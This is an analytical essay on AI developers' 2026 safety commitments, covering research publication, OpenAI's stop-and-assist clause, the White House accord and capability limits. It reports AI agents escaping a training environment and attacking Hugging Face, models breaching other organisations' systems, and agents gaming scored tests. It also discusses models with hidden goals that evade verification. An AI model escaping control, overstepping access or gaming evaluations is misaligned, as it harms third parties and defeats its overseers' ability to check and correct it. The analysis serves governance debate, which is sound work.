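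The AI Futures Project has made the most ambitious proposal, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July. The group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly through an agreement between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that one of the plan's principles is "total research transparency". Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI company's researchers can see and run any experiment they can run, but model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

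Under this rule, outsiders wouldn't have to guess which facts will turn out to matter, and rival researchers could point out a dangerous practice as soon as it began. But Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China, and it expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Total transparency also depends heavily on the plan's agreement between the two countries, because only that agreement would prevent the closer race that Bostrom feared openness would cause.

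OpenAI has written that independent research remains essential to alignment, and that AI companies have no lasting advantage over outsiders in many kinds of inquiry. This strengthens the case for lending outsiders the computing power to repeat the agents' experiments.

Delay is a compromise between publishing and withholding. A company might delay because, in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's race model, several small safety advances may do more good if developers receive them together. It might also wait until others have fixed a weakness. In both cases the delay needs an end date, because otherwise it can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

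### Deciding whether to release a result

A company that wanted to publish most of what its agents find could put each result through four questions:

1. Would it make AI systems more capable, and by how much?
2. Does it expose a weakness that someone could exploit?
3. Can outsiders check it with the material the company would release?
4. Who loses if the company keeps it private?

In 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy, for example, the agents had the model write answers that stuck to the truth when a user was mistaken, then trained it on those answers. This training adds no new knowledge to the model. It might make the product slightly better, because people can rely more on an assistant that doesn't just agree with them, but it wouldn't help a rival build a much more powerful model.

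The second question is easy here too, because the result doesn't help anyone attack a system. It confirms that a small public model sometimes gives in to its users, as researchers already knew many models do.

Outsiders can easily check the remedy because the model's weights and the code are public. They should use a different test from the one the agents tried to score well on. When Chen and colleagues asked for more original methods, the new sycophancy method did at least as well on the scored tests but worse in an open-ended audit.

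If Anthropic withheld the remedy, users of other companies' models would miss a possible improvement, and other developers might pay to repeat the search. Anthropic would keep a very small commercial advantage. The company should publish this result immediately and in full.

Many results are harder to classify. Pachocki wrote that progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined" with progress in AI as a whole. His main example is training on human feedback, which helped align early AI assistants and was also key to making them useful. A company that withheld every finding with a capability benefit would have kept one of the field's basic alignment methods secret. It makes more sense to compare a result's capability gain with its safety gain, and to ask how soon rivals would find it anyway. For instance, a way to align a model with far fewer examples would help careful developers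 with small budgets, but would also let a careless one release a product sooner.

If a result exposes a weakness in systems already in use, the company can warn the affected developers privately and publish once they have had time to fix it. The company may have to leave out details that would help an attacker, but it can still announce that it is withholding something, give the general reason and set a date to reconsider.

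The company's product managers are the wrong people to make the final decision on whether to publish, because the company bears most of the commercial cost of doing so, while secrecy mainly harms other people. An independent reviewer with access to the withheld results could at least check that the company isn't labeling its most profitable findings as dangerous.

### A proof can be checked by computer, an alignment result can't

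Even if a company published everything, readers would still have to decide what to believe. In mathematics, AI has made this easier. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a startup's system that proved a conjecture related to quantum computing within three days. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the proof. Readers only have to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one they care about, without having to trust the AI or follow its reasoning.

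A computer can confirm that an alignment experiment's code runs and produces the reported score, but not that a model with a good score will behave well when it has real power. Developers can't safely test this by giving a possibly dangerous model that power, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

Four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute examined this difficulty in May. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear standards of success, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may disagree about whether the work is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people misjudge in a consistent way. Agents that learn from those judgments will make mistakes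 that people tend to miss, even if the agents have no hidden aims.

Combining results is one such task. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 50% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten papers then each report evidence that is twice as likely if the model is honest. If the papers are independent, the chance of hidden goals falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption, they may together provide only as much evidence as one, which leaves the chance at 33%. A reviewer who mistakenly treats them as independent could approve a dangerous model even if each paper reports its own evidence correctly.

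People make this mistake with human research too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots. They also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might write a secret test of a model's honesty but save it under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Later, the research may depend on ideas that people can't follow at all.

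In most sciences, further experiments eventually expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light, and lost little by being wrong. But a developer that wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

The two Anthropic experiments avoid the worst of this problem because people chose clear measures of success in advance. Wen and colleagues also found that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. This supports the view of Leike, who worked on the April study, that checking research is easier than doing it. But he and his co-authors expect the ideas to become harder to verify if developers reward agents only for results. They suggest training agents to explain their work in a way people can follow.

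The amount of research is also a problem. One person spending two hours on each of the 1,601 methods in the August study would need 80 working weeks to read and assess them all. The locked papers make each method easier to understand but don't reduce the number of methods. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its own development if people can't keep up with what Claude writes.

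Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that capture most of its findings. People would have less to read, and a second agent could test the summary by trying to predict the original findings from it. The researchers also propose exercises in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. A company could run such an exercise before relying on its agents' research, and publish how many errors its reviewers missed.

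Publishing the research itself would bring in reviewers who don't share the company's assumptions or its interest in a quick approval. But most would probably need AI to get through so much material, and if they used the same company's models, they might miss the same errors.

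## 2026: Whether OpenAI's clause was triggered, and what took its place

OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause required more than publishing every alignment result its agents produced, which a company can do while still trying to win the race. By the fall of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning of the danger OpenAI had described in 2018, that a race would leave too little time for safety work. OpenAI issued new principles without the clause and did not stop competing with any other developer. The leading developers turned to promises that let all of them keep building.

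### What became of the clause

On April 26, Altman set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise, compared them with the Charter and found that OpenAI had shifted its attention from the long-term risks of AGI to AI's present effects on society and who holds power over it.

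None of the five principles obliges OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. The closest passage is under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This passage is broader than the Charter's clause in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a rival being close to AGI. But it states an expectation, not a commitment like the Charter's, and OpenAI would return to its own work afterward.

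Under adaptability, Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He didn't mention the Charter or explain why he had left out the clause.

However, OpenAI left the Charter on its website, and on June 24 it was still publishing the full clause, under an introduction that describes the Charter in the present tense as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. So for more than eight weeks OpenAI presented two sets of principles as current, and a reader could take the new ones as either a replacement or an addition. OpenAI has stopped repeating the promise, but it doesn't appear to have announced since June 24 that it has withdrawn the clause.

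### Whether anyone could enforce the Charter

OpenAI's nonprofit states its legal purpose in its Articles of Incorporation, not in the OpenAI Charter, which isn't a corporate charter despite its name. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that defends the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, quotes that purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The coalition argues that building AGI is only one way to pursue this purpose and must remain subordinate to it. It also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". On this view, helping a rival could fulfill OpenAI's legal purpose as well as building AGI first would. But the purpose is too general to determine when OpenAI should step aside.

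OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under a deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year later, describes California's terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company. It had to appoint another director who doesn't also sit on the company's board, and to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. These terms cover who oversees OpenAI but don't specify when it should stop competing.

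State attorneys general can sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, and they might still cite the Charter's clause as evidence of what OpenAI once thought that purpose required. OpenAI would probably answer that it serves humanity by building AGI itself and giving everyone access. A court might also hesitate to shut down a company's main business because of a condition that the company called only "typical".

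The Foundation's directors control the company, so they could act without a court. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the 11 don't also sit on the company's board. One of the two, Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who argued against pivotal acts, joined in September 2026. The nine who sit on both boards would have to weigh the charity's mission against the interests of the company's investors.

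Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had removed the reference to safety from the mission statement in its tax filing. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice the change. Without that reference, it is a little harder to argue that winning the race carelessly would violate the mission.

Musk's lawsuit doesn't seem to have tested the clause either. The trial produced testimony about the 2023 merger talks and evidence about deals with companies in which OpenAI's leaders own stakes. A court wouldn't need to consider whether OpenAI owed a rival any help to decide whether the company was allowed to pursue profit.

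### Whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind would qualify

Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the two rivals most likely to meet the clause's conditions. The first condition is that the rival is "value-aligned", presumably with the Charter's aim of benefiting everyone. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that society must have a say in how people use AI. Google's size and profit motive might count against Google DeepMind, but OpenAI can't consistently reject Google for having shareholders, because OpenAI now has a for-profit company and plans to sell shares to the public.

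The rival must also be "safety-conscious". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, had seven outside reviewers grade nine developers in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. By these grades, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would both qualify if a rival only has to be as careful as OpenAI, but even a C+ is not reassuring if the rival has to be careful enough to be trusted with AGI.

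Their recent records also give evidence for both sides. In the most serious incident of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which gives OpenAI a reason to doubt that it should finish first. But Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models got into other organizations' systems without authorization.

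The rival must also get close to AGI before OpenAI does. Neither Anthropic nor Google has clearly done so. Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart suggests a near tie. Outsiders can't know who is ahead unless both companies publish comparable measurements of their unreleased models.

### How close AGI is

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers wrote in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. By November he thought AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human intervention or understanding.

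Automating AI research, however, is different from automating most work. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, treats an AI that fully automates AI research as an earlier milestone than one that can do nearly all white-collar jobs. Even the later milestone might fall short of the Charter's AGI, because much valuable work is physical. Company leaders have seen models that outsiders haven't, so their expectations deserve some weight, but seeming close to AGI also helps a company attract investors.

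### Whether the trigger has been met

The strongest argument that OpenAI should already have stepped aside concerns Anthropic. By the institute's grades, Anthropic is at least as careful as OpenAI. If Anthropic's models can build their successors within a year, AGI in the Charter's sense could plausibly follow within another year, which would put the chance of success by December 2028 above 50%. OpenAI also described that threshold as only typical, so it could step aside at a lower probability. It wrote the clause to prevent a rushed final stage of AGI development, which both companies' leaders now fear.

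OpenAI could answer that the clause doesn't yet apply, because automating most work could take much longer than automating AI research, and nobody has shown Anthropic to be ahead. It could add that Anthropic, with a C+ for safety, isn't an obvious choice to build AGI with OpenAI's help.

People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the clause was triggered, because "a better-than-even chance of success" could mean a chance of building AGI first or of building it at all. Suppose there is a 70% chance that some company builds AGI within two years, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are equally likely to be first. Anthropic then has only about a 23% chance of being first within two years. But because the companies are so close, it might have a 60% chance of building AGI at all in that time. The trigger is then met only under the second meaning.

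If "success" means building AGI first, the clause could never apply to an even race between three developers, because each would have at most a 33% chance even if AGI were certain to arrive within two years. Yet stepping aside would help most in a close race, so it is more sensible to read "success" as building AGI at all. OpenAI never adopted either reading. The text is too ambiguous to determine whether the trigger has been met, and OpenAI remains the only judge.

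### Racing to the top

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they had a different idea of how one company could make the others safer. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on competitors copying a company's safety methods and good practices, and on the public learning from its analyses of risk. Unlike the clause, which would have required a developer that was behind to withdraw, this strategy never requires a company to withdraw, and Amodei thinks it still works to some extent for one that isn't in the lead.

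Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes other companies to build superintelligence faster by competing to build it, even as its good practices push them to be more careful. If even the best practices in the industry are inadequate, as he believes, the added care doesn't make up for the added speed. He also doubts some of the evidence from recruiting, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that didn't affect their choice. The companies they turned down would then get a false idea of what attracts people.

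Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't. This is hard to settle from public evidence, because outsiders rarely see the opportunities a company turned down.

The race to the top also depends on rivals being able to copy a practice without falling behind. A cheap training technique like the one in *Teaching Claude Why* meets that condition, but slowing down doesn't, because a company that slows to match one rival falls behind the others. In September, Amodei therefore asked for more than imitation, proposing that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements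 with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first step and wrote that the other two require coordination.

### Asking others to slow down too

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI companies, makes a similar argument. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signers include Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

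The signatures show that people near the top of competing companies want the option to slow down, but signing doesn't commit any company to use it. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

The government's response was much less ambitious. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

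- **Internal controls** monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses the controls.
- **A committee of independent directors** receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

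The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Mascellino. Neither account of the accord describes a duty to share safety findings with a competitor or to assist one. The accord's premise is almost the opposite of the clause's, since the signatories wrote that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely". The accord is also weaker on sharing than the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies promised to work toward exchanging information about risks.

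Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of alarming AI failures. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the controls into law, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The outside auditor may be the most useful part for other promises, because an auditor could at least report whether a company has kept its word.

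### Anthropic delays a model

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the extra time, at least six weeks, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

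Anthropic took these steps without waiting for its rivals, so they are better evidence of its sincerity than another call for coordination would be. Their direct effect is probably small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how far each measure would postpone AI's next milestones:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
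|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

The pretraining delay achieves so little in this model because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period affects the process that most worries Amodei, in which each model speeds up work on the next. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the 60–90-day wait are very uncertain, and thinks the 2–3 day figure is slightly too low.

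A short delay can still be useful as practice. Anthropic can learn from the 14-day wait what its researchers lose by working with an older model and whether they are tempted to make exceptions, which it would want to know before agreeing to a longer wait. But a six-week delay is a very different sacrifice from the one in the clause, because Anthropic still plans to train the model and hopes to lead. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the company would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

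### OpenAI publishes its scores and proposes shared limits

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Its two principles were "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a requirement to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

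Developers that share a limit need a shared way to measure how close they are to it. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the scores Pachocki gave: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

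If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the model with a score of 0.76 about 47%. A score of 0.69 would mean 50%. The probabilities differ only slightly, while the models' abilities differ greatly, and nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which score. It is therefore hard to choose a safe limit before a model has passed it.

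*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomes the measure but points out that perplexity covers only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same by OpenAI's own figures, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

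Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose models from Alder and Birch predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 76. If Alder's model divides the passage into 100 pieces, its score is 0.76 per piece. If Birch's divides it into 80 longer pieces, its score is 0.95. Birch would appear to be far behind and could keep building under a limit that stopped Alder. The companies would have to agree on which text and unit to use before they could set a shared limit.

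Publishing the scores was a real but modest sacrifice. Pachocki acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In the 2013 race model, such knowledge can make close rivals take fewer precautions. But a limit can restrain developers only if someone can measure it, so those who want to slow down together have to accept some of that risk. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too.

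Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They suggested only that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Under the proposal, a company that couldn't show adequate safeguards would have to stop at a threshold, so the education writer Stephen Downes is too harsh when he reads it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But until the developers choose a threshold, OpenAI can endorse the idea without changing what it does.

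### Acting alone and waiting for others

These measures fall into two groups. A company can carry out some of them alone, while others require its rivals or governments to act too:

| Measure | Who has to act | What a company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Some secrecy |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic | A few weeks on some of its work |
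| OpenAI's perplexity scores | OpenAI | Information about its progress |
| White House accord | Each signatory, for its own models | The cost of controls and audits |
| *Pacing the Frontier* statement | Governments | Nothing yet |
| Amodei's limits on the rate of progress | Developers, with government support | Possibly months or more of progress |
| OpenAI's capability limits | All frontier developers | Possibly the right to build a more powerful model |

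The companies have been willing to act alone when doing so requires little sacrifice, but they want others to join them when it requires more. OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI described the pause as "a real competitive cost". OpenAI cites this disadvantage to argue for shared rules, so that careful developers don't fall behind.

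The stop-and-assist clause belonged to neither group. It depended on a rival's progress, but not on the rival promising anything in return, and it would have required OpenAI to give up its chance of building AGI first. None of the newer measures would have a developer give up that much while requiring so little of its rivals.

A promise that depends on others isn't necessarily worse. If Alder will slow down only when Birch does, it doesn't risk losing the race by keeping its word, so Birch has more reason to believe it. But both can keep such promises without slowing down, since each can wait for the other and truthfully say that it was ready. To avoid this, they need a shared start date and someone who can tell each of them whether the other has slowed down.

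### Retreating from earlier promises

Developers once made stronger promises to pause development on their own. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to do so if their systems approached certain levels of danger. According to Axios, the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

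In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. In 2026, it dropped that promise and separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry. The proposals of the fall make the same division. Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company achieves little, but that was equally true in 2023, and the earlier promise was valuable because it didn't depend on anyone else.

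The index has limits as evidence. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers relied mostly on what companies had published, and only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey. The French developer Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights. These problems affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new policies.

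The reviewers also finished before Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's September pause. Both companies have now paused some work since weakening their promises to do so. Rivals can't plan around a pause they learn about only when it starts, though a company that pauses when it chooses may do more good than one with a strict promise it never has to keep.

### Ways to make a promise binding

A company that wants others to rely on its promise can give someone else the power to enforce it, for example through a contract. Alder could agree to pay Birch if Alder keeps competing after an agreed trigger, but the sum would have to be enormous. If stopping would cost Alder $50 billion, it would lose less by continuing and paying a $5 billion penalty. If a court has an even chance of enforcing the contract, even a $50 billion penalty is too small to deter Alder. Courts may also refuse to enforce a sum that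 looks like a punishment, and a contract between competitors to stop competing could break antitrust law. Alder could instead make the contract with a charity or a government, which would have less reason than Birch to release it in exchange for money.

Alder could also write the promise into its corporate charter. Its directors would then have a legal reason to keep it, and the company couldn't replace it just by publishing a new web page. OpenAI's experience shows how much this protection depends on who the directors are. The OpenAI nonprofit's purpose is in its Articles of Incorporation, and two attorneys general have reviewed how it controls the company, but most of the directors who would have to put that purpose first also oversee the business. A precise duty to step aside, together with nonprofit directors who have no role in the company, would bind OpenAI more tightly than its general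 purpose does.

A federal law would bind rivals too, so a careful company wouldn't have to trust its American competitors to slow down. Amodei wants one with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and further measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. Under his proposal, the government could block a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it. He also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have complied with the law.

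It would still have to worry about foreign ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement necessary. He also prefers limits on the computing power companies use for AI research to rules that depend on judging whether a model is safe enough. Computing power is easier to measure, though a cap would slow useful research as well as dangerous research. None of Amodei's five elements would make a developer assist a rival. A law could more easily require companies to share safety findings, because it could define what they must share and by when.

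Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, can support any of these arrangements. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and he wants the law to require them everywhere. They can't punish a company, and a company that admits them voluntarily could presumably make them leave. But they make it much harder to break a promise in secret.

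They also need a promise they can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is ahead of the science, because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and a good score may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on the test.

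An evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm from Anthropic's records that nobody used a new model for research during the first 14 days. An evaluator inside OpenAI could confirm that it had canceled a training run or sent a rival the data it promised. Neither could be as sure that a rival was "value-aligned" or had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Before an evaluator could enforce a promise like OpenAI's, the company would have to replace those conditions with ones an outsider can observe, such as a model passing an agreed set of tests.
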